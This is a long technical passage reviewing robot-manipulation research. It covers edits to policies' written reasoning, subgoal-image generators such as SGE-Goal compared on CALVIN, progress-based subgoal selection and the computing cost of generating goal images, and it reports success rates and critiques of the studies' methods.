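Written reasoning is easier to edit than a picture, and *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) has already run the replacement test on it, using DeepThinkVLA. This 2.9-billion-parameter policy writes a short text about the scene and the next movement before each chunk of ten actions. The action step receives the camera image, the instruction and this text, so here too the instruction can affect the actions directly.

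Their edit replaces every object name in a text with another name from a fixed list. For example, "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the reasoning or both, and measured how often the robot completed the original task. They ran 600 attempts per condition on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, where the robot can't tell from the scene which task the user wants.

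| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows contain the main test. The policy received the same wrong instruction in both, and restoring the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.7 to 63.8. All ten tasks improved, but by very different amounts. Success rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack. The reasoning was the only input that still specified the original goal, so the actions must depend on its content.

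The actions do not depend on the reasoning alone. Before the main run, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the undisturbed level, because they expected the reasoning to determine the object almost by itself. The actual shortfall was 38.0 points. Some of it may come from the wrong instruction acting through the direct path, and some from the conflict between the two texts. The replacement reasoning also reached the network in a slightly different format, and they did not measure how this affected success. Because the test removes wrong reasoning and adds correct reasoning in one step, it does not show how the policy would perform with no reasoning at all.

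Success fell by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct but the reasoning was wrong, the condition that corresponds to the bottle instruction with the eggplant picture. The score counts only the original task, but Trinh and colleagues also looked at recordings of five attempts to turn on the stove. In three of them, the edited reasoning named an object that was not in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, it named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot handled the cream cheese and failed at the task. Five attempts are very few, but they suggest that wrong reasoning redirects the arm mainly when the object it names is in the scene.

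*When Reasoning Helps Action* (October 2026) finds nearly the opposite. It also replaces a policy's written reasoning, changing one kind of claim at a time: whether the gripper holds something, which object is involved, where things are, or what to do next. The edits did not move the action in the direction they called for. For instance, replacing "grasp" with "release" changed the gripper's approach to the target by an average of 0.1 millimetres, indistinguishable from zero. The gripper command differed from the original in 18.8% of the edited chunks, fewer than when the reasoning was gibberish. How much an edit changed the action did not depend on how relevant the edited claim was to the movement.

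This is an example of the case in the last row of the eggplant table, where the text affects the action but the action does not follow the text. The camera image may explain part of this, because it often shows whether the gripper should close, whereas only language can identify the task in LIBERO-Goal. However, the effects of editing object names had no consistent direction either, so the policies themselves probably differ. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, TRAP, that paired policies' reasoning with mismatched instructions, with results that varied by model. One policy, GraspVLA, carried out the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

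Results for text subgoals don't show whether subgoal images control the action. A written step usually repeats the object name from the instruction, so a network can often learn the same movement from either the step or the instruction. A real future frame also shows where the gripper will be, which the instruction does not, so the network is more likely to learn to use the frame during training. But in the training recordings, the instruction and the future frame always indicate the same object, so the network may learn to identify the object from the instruction and use the image only for the grip.

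### The missing swap

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to give a policy a clear subgoal image of the wrong object while keeping the scene, instruction and weights the same. Several results come close. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* keeps GR-MG frozen and gives it goal images from different generators. Success at a single task ranged from 50.3% to 73.1%, so the content of the image matters even though the policy also receives the instruction. With the worst images, the policy fell below the 59.0% it reached with text alone, and GIFT's degraded images had a similar effect on OpenVLA. But every generator was meant to depict the requested task. The lower success rates show that bad images do harm, but it remains unknown whether the arm did what those images showed.

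π0.7's reversed task is suggestive in another way, since the images helped the robot overcome a pattern in its training data. There, however, the picture and the instruction agreed with each other, and both conflicted with habit. The test does not reveal which of the two the policy would follow if they disagreed.

The design used by Trinh and colleagues would work for subgoal images with little change. In the bottle and eggplant scene, the instruction can name either object and the subgoal image can show either, which gives four combinations, two of them conflicting. If the arm takes the pictured object in both conflicting combinations, the image controls the choice, and if it takes the named object in both, the instruction does. If it takes the eggplant in all four combinations, it is biased towards eggplants, and a test with only one conflicting combination could make that bias look like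 control by the image.

CoT-VLA and π0.7 can both be given the wrong picture without new training. For CoT-VLA, the software can run the image step with "put the eggplant into the pot" and pass the resulting 1,024 codes to the action step with the bottle instruction. It would have to recompute the network's internal features from those codes, because the stored features also contain traces of the eggplant instruction. It would also have to repeat the swap in every cycle, since the network otherwise generates a new picture of the bottle after ten actions. In π0.7, the pictures from all the cameras would have to show the same wrong object.

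## Which properties of the image matter for control?

An image generated for "put carrot on plate" might show the gripper holding a spoon, leave the carrot beside the plate, add a second plate, or get the scene right but make the carrot look like plastic. A robot may fail because of one of these faults but succeed despite another. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* investigates which faults matter by giving one fixed policy images from nine generators and comparing the images' properties with the robot's success.

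### Nine generators for the same policies

Most of the tests use CALVIN. For each of 1,087 test cases, an image generator takes the current camera image and the instruction and produces a picture of the scene after the task. A policy with frozen weights then tries to reach the state in the picture.

The researchers used two published policies, GR-MG's, which receives the instruction as well as the picture, and a version of SuSIE's controller that receives no text. Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) trained this version for *GHIL-Glue*, their method for helping controllers cope with faulty subgoals. The researchers also fine-tuned a third policy from the open robot model Octo and tested it mainly with pictures alone.

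Two of the nine generators are proprietary image editors, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5. Three are open editors: Qwen Image Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 klein. Two more are SuSIE's image model and Clover, which generates future frames for robots. The last two are versions of the FLUX models that the researchers fine-tuned with their own method, SGE-Goal.

Both published policies normally receive a series of nearby subgoals, but in this study they get a single picture of the finished task, which lowers all the scores. Even with a real image of the finished task, the GHIL-Glue controller succeeds in only 39.0% of cases. In its own paper, where it receives new subgoals along the way, it completes the first instruction in 95.2% of chains. The study's scores are therefore useful for comparing generators, but they are a poor measure of how well a complete system works. They especially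 understate SuSIE's performance, because its image model learned to show the next moments rather than the end of the task.

### Where the object is, where it will be, then the picture

An ordinary image editor has to determine which object to move, where to put it and what the result looks like, all in one process. SGE-Goal separates these problems. For "put carrot on plate", it works as follows:

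1. Pretrained detection models look for the carrot in the photograph, and a segmentation model outlines it. The result is a mask, a black-and-white image that marks the carrot's pixels. This step needs no new training.
2. A fine-tuned image model receives the photograph, the instruction and the mask, and generates another mask that marks where the carrot will be.
3. A separately fine-tuned image model receives the photograph, the instruction and both masks, and generates the goal image.

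The model in the third step also learns to leave the rest of the scene alone. Write *M* for an image that is 1 inside either mask and 0 elsewhere. The training loss is then:

L = L_image + 7 · average over all pixels of [(1 − M) · (g − o)]²

L_image is the usual loss for this kind of image model. The other term compares the generated picture *g* with the camera image *o*, but only outside the masks. Moving the plate or tinting the table in *g* increases this term, but moving the carrot from one mask to the other does not. Training includes the term only when little noise is left in the picture, because a heavily noised picture cannot be usefully compared with the camera image.

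A program extracts the training examples from robot videos without manual labelling. It tracks the objects, determines which ones moved, and looks for the moment when the gripper releases them for the last time. This produced about 22,000 training examples from CALVIN and 41,000 from Bridge-V2. The program sometimes makes mistakes. In one example, it took the goal frame too early, while a toy duck was still hanging from the gripper.

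To find out what the masks contribute, the researchers trained versions without them. These are the success rates with GR-MG's policy:

| Version | FLUX.1 Kontext, one task | FLUX.1 Kontext, five tasks | FLUX.2 klein, one task | FLUX.2 klein, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both masks | 73.1% | 30.9% | 71.8% | 17.3% |
| Only the mask of the current position | 60.1% | 3.5% | 63.5% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuned without masks | 50.7% | 1.1% | 60.0% | 1.9% |
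| Not fine-tuned | 50.3% | 2.6% | 52.0% | 2.9% |

The mask of the final position makes the biggest difference. Fine-tuning FLUX.1 Kontext on CALVIN without masks hardly changed its success on single tasks, so exposure to CALVIN images cannot explain the whole gain. For FLUX.2 klein, however, exposure alone added 8 points. The comparison doesn't show how the masks help. They give the model a location, but they also define the area that the extra loss protects, so a version without masks presumably loses that protection too.

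### Adherence and photorealism

The researchers scored the pictures on 15 properties with an automated evaluator, which agreed with human judgements 91.7% of the time on 278 examples. Two of the properties measure adherence, meaning whether the right object has changed and whether it has reached the right place or state. Another is photorealism, which a picture lacks if, for example, it looks like a drawing or its surfaces are waxy or too smooth.

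The table shows the share of each generator's CALVIN pictures that passed these three tests, and the success rates on single tasks.

| Generator | Right object | Right final state | Photorealistic | Success, GR-MG | Success, GHIL-Glue controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal (FLUX.1 Kontext) | 36.1% | 46.1% | 43.3% | 73.1% | 29.2% |
| SGE-Goal (FLUX.2 klein) | 34.8% | 46.9% | 22.4% | 71.8% | 22.8% |
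| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 35.0% | 45.9% | 68.8% | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Clover | 31.9% | 36.2% | 1.4% | 63.2% | 17.3% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen Image Edit | 25.9% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 59.4% | 7.2% |
| SuSIE | 23.1% | 18.0% | 0.1% | 55.8% | 6.1% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 18.4% | 20.3% | 48.5% | 52.0% | 2.9% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 13.2% | 14.9% | 39.9% | 50.3% | 2.6% |

Clover and GPT Image 1.5 depict the right object about equally often. Two thirds of GPT Image 1.5's pictures pass as photographs and hardly any of Clover's do, yet the robot did better with Clover's pictures under both policies.

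The researchers measured the overall pattern with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For single tasks with GR-MG, the correlation between success and whether the predicted image showed the right object was 0.98. It was 0.92 for showing the right final state and 0.03 for photorealism. Averaged over chains of one to five tasks, the correlations for adherence were between 0.88 and 0.95 for the two published policies, and those for photorealism were at most 0.25 in absolute value.

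Other work also suggests that good-looking images are not enough for good control. Removing the progress estimate from *GR-MG*'s image model left the pictures looking good, but they no longer matched the instruction well. The share of chains with all five tasks completed fell from 64.4% to 56.3%, while a standard measure of similarity between the generated pictures and the real future frames fell only from 0.730 to 0.721. CoT-VLA also beat the diffusion-based SuSIE on Bridge-V2, although *CoT-VLA* acknowledges that diffusion models produce better-looking pictures.

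Two benchmarks had similar results for generated video. *World-in-World* (2025) tests video models by having an agent choose actions using their predictions, and reports that visual quality alone does not guarantee success. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed only limited improvement on robot-specific measures.

### How far the correlation goes

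Nine generators are a small sample, and two of them are fine-tuned versions of two others, so the nine are not fully independent. The researchers' permutation test shows that a correlation of 0.98 would be very unlikely if scores were assigned to generators at random, but the test treats all nine as independent.

The researchers' own two generators don't produce the pattern. Without SGE-Goal, ranking the remaining seven generators by how often they show the right object gives the same order as ranking them by GR-MG's success on single tasks. The correlation with photorealism rises to about 0.32, which is hard to tell from zero with seven generators.

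However, adherence does not explain why SGE-Goal beats Gemini. According to the evaluator, Gemini's pictures show the right object in 35.0% of cases and the right final state in 45.9%, almost the same as SGE-Goal's 36.1% and 46.1%. But GR-MG's success rate was 9.8 percentage points higher with SGE-Goal's pictures than with Gemini's, and the GHIL-Glue controller's was more than twice as high. A ranking hides this because it shows only that Gemini is slightly behind.

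Precision may account for some of the gap. A yes-or-no question about whether the block is in the drawer does not measure whether it lies two centimetres too far to the left, and the final mask could well improve the precision of its position. SGE-Goal's pictures may also show gripper positions and objects more like those the policies trained on, because SGE-Goal, unlike Gemini, was fine-tuned on CALVIN recordings. *World-in-World* likewise found that further training on recorded actions and observations helped more than switching to a better pretrained video generator.

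GR-MG succeeded in 73.1% of single tasks even though only 36.1% of its pictures passed the evaluator's right-object test. Either the evaluator rejects many correct pictures, or the policy often succeeds with incorrect ones, perhaps because it also receives the instruction.

Unrelated colour changes also correlated with success for the three CALVIN policies, with strengths of 0.78, 0.65 and 0.87. For the Octo policy, they predicted success as well as adherence did. The paper gives the strength of these correlations but not their direction, so it is unclear whether the more successful generators changed colours less, or changed them more because they edited the scene more.

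Overall editing-quality scores were also somewhat predictive, with a correlation of about 0.67. They were misleading mainly at the top of the ranking, where the proprietary editors came first.

The researchers could test their explanation more directly with the data they already have, by comparing how often the robot succeeds when a single generator's pictures show the right object and when they don't. This would remove the other differences between generators, such as training data and image style.

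Results on SIMPLER-Bridge are much less certain. With the GHIL-Glue controller and 96 attempts per generator, Gemini succeeded 12 times (12.5%), and the two SGE-Goal versions succeeded 10 times (10.4%) and 8 times (8.3%). Twelve successes in 96 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 21%, so the order of the top three could easily change in a repeat.

The researchers attribute Gemini's lead there to better adherence, but Gemini scored higher on only one of the two adherence measures. Its pictures showed the right final state more often than those of the better SGE-Goal version (55.8% against 45.1%), but the right object less often (43.1% against 51.7%). The lead was only two successes, so it may be due to chance. Photorealism again had almost no correlation with success (0.02).

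### What happens over five tasks

In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, SGE-Goal reached 30.9% on chains of five tasks with GR-MG, while Gemini reached 4.4%. The paper attributes Gemini's decline to errors that accumulate in its pictures. Errors can accumulate because the generator edits the picture it generated for the previous task instead of receiving a new photograph. If the first picture shifts the drawer slightly, the second starts from a shifted drawer and may shift it again.

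Some decline is inevitable, since a chain of tasks gives the robot more chances to fail. If each task succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the robot would complete five in a row with probability *p*⁵. For Gemini, this is 0.633⁵, or about 10.2%.

| Input to GR-MG's policy | One task | Five tasks, if independent | Five tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and SGE-Goal picture | 73.1% | 20.9% | 30.9% |
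| Text and Gemini picture | 63.3% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Text alone | 59.0% | 7.1% | 0.2% |

SGE-Goal does better than it would if success on each task were independent of the others. This can happen when some chains are easier than others, because a robot that has completed four tasks is probably in one of the easy chains. Gemini does worse than independence would imply, which fits accumulating errors. But text alone falls furthest below that prediction, and it has no picture in which errors could accumulate, so later tasks must also be harder for some other reason. For example, the robot starts them from wherever the previous movement ended, which may be a position that is rare in the training recordings.

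The Octo policy provides another check, because the researchers also ran its chains with real goal images. Even with these, success fell from 36.2% for one task to 0.3% for five, close to the 0.6% expected if each task succeeded independently at the one-task rate.

With Gemini's pictures, the Octo policy completed two tasks in 6.7% of cases, more than the 4.4% expected if success on each task were independent. This result shows no sign of the accumulating errors that seem to hurt Gemini with GR-MG. With GPT Image 1.5's pictures, the policy had the same success rate on single tasks but completed two in only 2.1% of cases. Accumulating errors may well be a problem for some combinations of generator and policy, but they don't explain failure in long chains generally.

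The sevenfold lead over Gemini also depends on editing one generated picture after another. A robot can instead take a new photograph after each task, so that the generator starts from the real scene. SuSIE, CoT-VLA and π0.7 take new photographs throughout an attempt. The study did not test Gemini with new photographs.

### Pictures against words

The researchers conclude from the same tests that goal images work better than text alone for chains of every length. But the comparison is unfair to text, because GR-MG's policy never trained on text without an image.

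A fairer comparison comes from *GR-MG* itself, which retrained the policy for each kind of input. The policy completed all five tasks in 47.7% of chains with text alone, 48.1% with pictures alone, and 64.4% with both. Neither input was clearly better than the other, but having both helped a lot.

Other policies differ in whether text helps when they already have a goal image. According to *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, an earlier system called MUTEX succeeded in 61.6% of simulated tasks with a goal image, 50.1% with text and 59.2% with both, so adding text to the image did not help. For the Octo policy, adding the instruction to a real goal image raised success from 36.2% to 50.1%.

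Adding the instruction also made the Octo policy much less sensitive to picture quality. Its success rate ranged from 15.6% to 35.6% across generators with pictures alone, and from 45.3% to 49.3% with the instruction added. The researchers conclude that the policy largely ignores the picture when it has a correct instruction. This may be partly because each training example contained either a picture or an instruction, so the policy never learned to combine them. GR-MG was trained on both together, and its success still depended heavily on the generator.

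With GR-MG, SGE-Goal's images did almost as well as real ones (73.1% against 73.6%), but the instruction that GR-MG also receives may have compensated for their remaining faults. With the GHIL-Glue controller, which receives no instruction, real images reached 39.0% and SGE-Goal's 29.2%.

Real images had a larger advantage in *PILOT* (2026), which describes a different system from the PILOT model in *Motion Chain of Thought*. On LIBERO's long tasks, its controller succeeded in 60% of attempts with generated subgoals and 88% with frames from an expert's recording. CoT-VLA also appeared to do better with real goal images.

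### Choosing better subgoals and tolerating bad ones

An engineer can improve the subgoal image or make the controller less sensitive to flaws in the image. Hatch and colleagues do both, and their results show that the two approaches depend on each other.

Image models sometimes generate a plausible next moment that does not advance the instructed task. In one attempt to put a red bell pepper in a bowl, such a subgoal made the robot hesitate and drop the pepper. Giving the text more weight during image generation did not solve the problem, so one method generates four to eight candidate subgoals and uses a separate classifier network to choose one.

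The classifier *f* receives the camera image *o*, a candidate subgoal *g* and the instruction *l*, and estimates the probability that going from *o* to *g* makes progress on *l*. Training adjusts it to maximise:

average of log f(o, g, l) over correct examples + average of log(1 − f(o, g, l)) over incorrect examples

Correct examples come from successful recordings, with a subgoal 16 to 24 steps after the current frame. The program makes the incorrect ones by changing a correct example in one of three ways:

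- In 40% of them, it replaces the instruction with one from another recording.
- In another 40%, it swaps the current image and the subgoal, so the robot appears to undo its progress.
- In the remaining 20%, it replaces the subgoal with a frame from elsewhere.

The swapped examples matter because both images contain the right objects and only the direction is wrong. Without them, the classifier could learn to approve any picture that contains a carrot and a plate.

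Hatch and colleagues changed the controller's training to make it more tolerant of mismatches between the camera image and the generated subgoal. Developers often crop training images at random and alter their brightness, contrast and colours, so that a network learns to cope with such variation. SuSIE's training applies the same changes to the camera image and the subgoal, so their colours always match. In use they often don't, because the subgoal comes from a generator. In CALVIN's unfamiliar environment, SuSIE's image model often produced blocks of the wrong shape or colour. Hatch and colleagues therefore choose the random changes separately for each image, and train the classifier in the same way.

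They tested both measures with SuSIE and with UniPi, which generates a video and infers the movements from it. The scores are the average number of instructions completed in a row, out of five.

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| Classifier only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Separate image changes only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

The classifier alone barely helped SuSIE. Choosing a better subgoal is of little use if artefacts in the chosen image prevent the controller from following it. UniPi benefited more from the classifier and less from the image changes. Hatch and colleagues suggest this is because UniPi's controller compares two generated frames, which tend to have the same artefacts, while SuSIE's compares a generated image with a real photograph.

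On a real WidowX arm, the paper's version of SuSIE succeeded in 84 of 120 attempts, compared with 65 for the original and 74 for OpenVLA. That is a 29% increase over the original. The paper gives 23% because it divides the gain by the new score, and its overall figure of 25% is too low for the same reason.

These results limit what we can conclude from the near-zero correlation with photorealism. Hatch and colleagues trained the GHIL-Glue controller specifically to ignore differences in appearance, and the Octo policy was also trained with separate image changes, so it is not surprising that both tolerate strange textures. SuSIE's original controller would probably have been more sensitive to them, since separate image changes improved its score so much. Whether appearance matters therefore depends on the controller's training as well as the image.

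Hatch and colleagues decided against training on generated pictures because they vary too much to match what happened in a particular recording. Ai and colleagues later did train on generated pictures for π0.7. Neither team compares the two approaches.

### Sorting errors by their effect

For control, it is more useful to sort image errors by what they do to the robot than by how they look.

| Error in the picture | Example | Likely effect | Possible remedy |
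|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or destination | The banana goes into the bowl instead of the drawer | The robot starts the wrong task, unless it can use the instruction to correct the error | A progress classifier, or masks for the object and its destination |
| Unreachable pose | The gripper is in a position the controller cannot reach from here | The arm stops short or misses the grasp | A filter that estimates what the controller can reach |
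| Invented object | A new block appears in the drawer | Little if it is in the background, possibly serious near the gripper | A penalty for changes outside the masks |
| Wrong texture or colour | The carrot looks like plastic | Little, if the controller has learned to ignore it | Separate image changes in training |

The best-documented cause of trouble is a subgoal image that shows the wrong object or destination. In a test by Hatch and colleagues, the instruction was to put a banana into a drawer, but the classifier chose a subgoal that showed the banana going into a bowl. The controller, which received no text instruction, moved the arm to the pictured position. The robot recovered only because the next set of subgoals showed the drawer again. Generating new subgoals often can therefore limit the damage from a single bad image, provided the robot has not yet done something it cannot undo.

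SGE-Goal's masks do not prevent all such errors. When a yellow duck was hidden in a box, the detection models outlined a yellow pepper instead, and the later steps would move the wrong object. In another case, the final mask showed the right object, a fork, but put it on top of a pot instead of to its left.

The effect of invented objects is harder to determine. Across the three CALVIN policies and SIMPLER-Bridge, they correlated with success at between 0.05 and 0.29 in absolute value. But an average for a whole generator combines harmless inventions in the background with ones close to the gripper. In one of SGE-Goal's images, the gripper has picked up a blue block and a magenta block has appeared where the blue one was. A controller without text might try to reproduce that extra block, but it could probably ignore a new cup at the edge of the table.

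Unreachable poses are the least studied of the four. The GHIL-Glue classifier checks whether a picture shows progress, not whether the controller can reach the pictured state, and Hatch and colleagues leave a reachability filter to future work. *PILOT*'s generated subgoals did worse than an expert's. The paper lists unreachable subgoals as one possible reason, along with poor timing, limited visual quality and videos that never show the task completed, but does not measure these factors separately. None of the 15 properties in *Goal Images Are Control Targets* covers reachability. SGE-Goal's pictures may have worked better than Gemini's partly because SGE-Goal was trained on CALVIN recordings, in which a robot had reached every pictured state.

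## How far ahead should the image look, and what does generating it cost?

A controller's ability to reach a subgoal depends partly on how far in the future the subgoal is. An image of the scene a fraction of a second ahead barely differs from the current camera image, so it gives the controller little guidance. A subgoal many seconds away may require a longer movement than the controller has learned to make. The generator also has to guess more about a distant subgoal. If the robot is about to pick up a carrot, for example, the carrot's position is already known, but it could lie at any angle once the robot has put it on a plate.

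Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Incorporating Task Progress Knowledge for Subgoal Generation in Robotic Manipulation*, tested one controller with nearer and farther goal images on 34 CALVIN tasks, with around 30 attempts per task. The controller succeeded in 50.6% of attempts when given a real picture of the finished task, and in 86.2% when given real frames from intermediate moments. However, it had trained on stretches of 8 to 20 steps, while a CALVIN demonstration lasts about 64. The result shows that a goal beyond the controller's training range works badly, but a controller trained on longer stretches might cope better.

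### Fixed distances and natural endpoints

SuSIE and CoT-VLA both learn to depict a moment within a fixed range of steps ahead. Zhao and colleagues set CoT-VLA's range by hand for each training dataset, from 1 to 2 steps for one dataset to 5 to 10 for Bridge and 20 to 24 for another. Some of this variation probably reflects different recording rates, but someone still has to choose a range for every new dataset.

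How far ahead the subgoal is also affects how much of the movement the image can specify. CoT-VLA predicts ten actions per image, so a Bridge subgoal five steps ahead shows the scene halfway through those actions but not where the last five should lead.

Setting the target image a fixed number of steps ahead works best if everyone who recorded demonstrations moved at a similar speed. After 12 steps, a fast operator may already be pulling a drawer open while a slow one is still approaching the handle. Using the end of the sub-step as the target, as π0.7 does, avoids this problem, but people have to mark where each sub-step ends, and the pictured state may be far ahead when the sub-step is long.

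### Choosing subgoals by progress

Kang and Kuo's system, TaKSIE, looks for important moments in each demonstration automatically. It uses R3M, a vision network pretrained on first-person video so that frames close together in time have similar features. Write M(o_i) for the features of frame *i* and M(o_T) for those of the last frame. The program calculates the distance between them for every frame:

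d_i = ‖M(o_i) − M(o_T)‖

The program smooths the distance curve and selects frames just before the distance starts to fall, at least seven frames apart. Kang and Kuo describe these as points the robot must reach before it can make obvious progress. For "open the drawer", the program selects a frame with the gripper above the handle and another with the gripper inserted in it. Selecting a frame every 16 steps instead misses the step between these two, when the gripper aligns with the handle.

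This procedure yields on average 2.74 subgoals per CALVIN demonstration, including the final frame, and 1.6 per real-robot demonstration. Many of the real-robot demonstrations must therefore have had only one subgoal, presumably the final frame.

TaKSIE also tracks progress while the robot acts. A recurrent network keeps a memory of the subgoals so far. Without this memory, a robot told to pick up a cup might receive a subgoal showing one cup and then, halfway there, a subgoal showing another. A separate program compares the features of the current camera image with those of the subgoal. The system generates a new subgoal when their similarity reaches 0.96 or after 20 steps. The image generator also receives an opposite instruction to steer away from, such as "close the drawer" when the task is to open it.

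Kang and Kuo retrained SuSIE for comparison and tested both systems on 1,000 chains of five tasks, in three runs. They used CALVIN's environment D for both training and testing, so the scores are not comparable with SuSIE's earlier results in an unfamiliar environment.

| Version | Completed all five tasks | Average tasks completed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| SuSIE | 33.7% | 2.80 |
| TaKSIE | 40.8% | 3.18 |
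| TaKSIE, new subgoal at fixed intervals | 38.2% | 3.04 |
| TaKSIE, no memory of earlier subgoals | 40.1% | 3.11 |
| TaKSIE, no opposite instruction | 38.1% | 3.07 |
| TaKSIE with LIV features | 31.3% | 2.78 |
| TaKSIE with CLIP features | 28.5% | 2.65 |

TaKSIE completes only 0.14 fewer tasks on average when it replaces subgoals at fixed intervals instead of when each one is reached, so knowing when a subgoal has been reached explains less than half of its lead over SuSIE. The features used to measure progress matter more. With features from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures to captions, TaKSIE does worse than SuSIE, so choosing subgoals by progress helps only if progress is measured well. In one example, where the task was to rotate a block, the frame selected using CLIP's features showed the block already turned, which is almost the finished task.

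On a real Franka arm, TaKSIE succeeded in 71.9% of attempts on average and SuSIE in 56.3%. Most of the difference came from a few kinds of task. TaKSIE lifted a block in 80% of attempts and SuSIE in 20%, while SuSIE was slightly better at turning off lights and placing blocks on the table. Kang and Kuo attribute SuSIE's weaker results to the recordings, which ranged from 10 to 104 steps because the operators worked at different speeds. In an unfamiliar CALVIN environment, TaKSIE led by only 2.5 percentage points (73.7% against 71.2%).

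### Replacing a picture that has gone stale

The systems also differ in how long they keep each picture:

| System | What the picture shows | When the system replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| SuSIE, real robot | The scene 11 to 13 steps ahead | After 20 steps |
| CoT-VLA | The scene a set range of steps ahead | After each chunk of 10 actions |
| TaKSIE | The next important moment | When the scene looks similar enough, or after 20 steps |
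| π0.7 | The end of the current sub-step | When the sub-step changes, or after 4 seconds |

The steps in this table last different amounts of time. Four seconds is 200 control steps on most of π0.7's robots, which run at 50 steps per second, but 80 on the UR5e arms, which run at 20. Ai and colleagues chose four seconds to match SuSIE, which implies that SuSIE's 20 steps also last about four seconds.

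Suppose the subgoal shows the gripper holding a carrot above the plate, and the carrot slips out on the way. The robot can no longer reach the pictured state without first picking up the carrot again. SuSIE's controller receives new camera images that show the carrot on the table, but its goal still shows the carrot in the gripper. The controller may keep moving the empty gripper toward the pictured position until the 20 steps are over. SuSIE then generates the next subgoal from a new camera image, and this subgoal can show the gripper returning to the carrot.

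CoT-VLA replaces its picture sooner, but it takes no new photograph during the ten actions, so the network cannot detect the dropped carrot in that time. TaKSIE's similarity check only detects when the robot has reached a subgoal. If the missing carrot keeps the similarity below 0.96, the old picture stays in use for the full 20 steps, even though the subgoal has become unsuitable.

π0.7 can respond earlier if the language model that chooses its sub-steps, or a person coaching the robot, changes the text from "put the carrot on the plate" to "pick up the carrot". This change triggers a new picture at once. If the carrot slips while the sub-step is still "pick up the carrot", the text may not change, and the old picture can remain until the four seconds are over.

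Replacing the subgoal images more often would limit these problems. Black and colleagues kept each of SuSIE's subgoals for 20 steps to save computation, and cite the conventional view that replacing them more often would make control more robust. But each new image is a new random sample, so frequent replacement creates more chances for the subgoal to switch from one grasp to another. It also multiplies the computation needed to generate images.

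### What a picture costs

CoT-VLA generates one picture for every ten actions and is about seven times slower than a model that predicts the actions directly, so about six sevenths of its computing time probably goes into the picture. Generating a new picture for every action would take roughly ten times as much computing time. Executing actions in chunks therefore saves computing time, though it leaves the robot without feedback during each chunk. Zhao and colleagues expect faster image generation and language model inference to help.

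π0.7's image generator is a larger model. It processes nearly 10,000 tokens for one set of subgoal images, in 25 denoising steps. Ai and colleagues split the work across four H100 GPUs, which are powerful data-centre processors, and reduced the precision of the largest calculations to 8 bits. With these and other optimisations, one set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds.

The policy is much faster than the image generator. On a single H100, each run takes 38 milliseconds in the policy's simplest form and up to 127 milliseconds with subgoal images and a memory of past frames. On a robot that takes 50 steps per second, the policy runs about 8 to 13 times in four seconds. Even if each run takes 127 milliseconds, generating one set of subgoal images uses three to five times as much GPU time as all those runs together.

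If the arm had to wait for each set of pictures, it would stand still for almost a quarter of the time. Ai and colleagues avoid this by running the image generator in a parallel thread, so the policy continues with the old pictures until the new ones are ready. But the system requests new pictures every four seconds and takes 1.25 seconds to generate them, so the policy can still be using pictures based on a photograph more than five seconds old.

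This delay matters less for a distant subgoal than for a near one. SuSIE's subgoals show a moment about 2.2 to 2.6 seconds ahead, so a delay of 1.25 seconds would use up about half of that lead. A picture of the open fridge door stays useful until the door is open. The end-of-sub-step target therefore suits a slow generator, although Ai and colleagues do not give this as their reason for choosing it.

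Another way to save time is to generate fewer pictures. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* uses one picture per simple task, such as opening a drawer. Generating each picture requires several detection models and two image models, but this work isn't repeated while the arm is moving. The picture therefore cannot reflect anything that goes wrong during the task. Latent subgoals such as LaWAM's save time by predicting features instead of generating an image.

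### Skipping predictions that do not help

Generating the future wastes time if it does not improve the action, and it can make the action worse. *Utility-WAM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It built on Fast-WAM, the world action model that skips future prediction when acting, and trained one network to choose actions both with and without a generated future. That future is a short video rather than a single subgoal image. Both cases use the same weights, so the comparison is cleaner than the one between Fast-WAM's separately trained versions.

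On average, the generated future made little difference. It raised success on LIBERO from 97.4% to 98.2% and lowered it on RoboTwin 2.0 from 91.9% to 91.1%. Its effect varied more by task, and it lowered success on 7 of 40 LIBERO tasks and 21 of 50 RoboTwin tasks. On two RoboTwin tasks success fell sharply, by 54 percentage points for pressing a stapler and 34 for placing a can in a basket. Fast-WAM's video-generating versions had also done badly on both tasks.

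The other 19 RoboTwin tasks lost at most 2.5 points each, or five of 200 attempts, so some of these losses may be due to chance. Without the two severe cases, the predicted future would have raised the RoboTwin average by about one point. It also raised success on LIBERO's long tasks by 2.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues define the action delta, Δa, as the action with the future minus the action without it, both starting from the same random noise. They then compare both actions with the one a person chose in the demonstration. If *r* is the person's action minus the action without the future, and *D* is the number of values in the action, the benefit of the future is:

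u = (2 · ⟨r, Δa⟩ − ‖Δa‖²) / D

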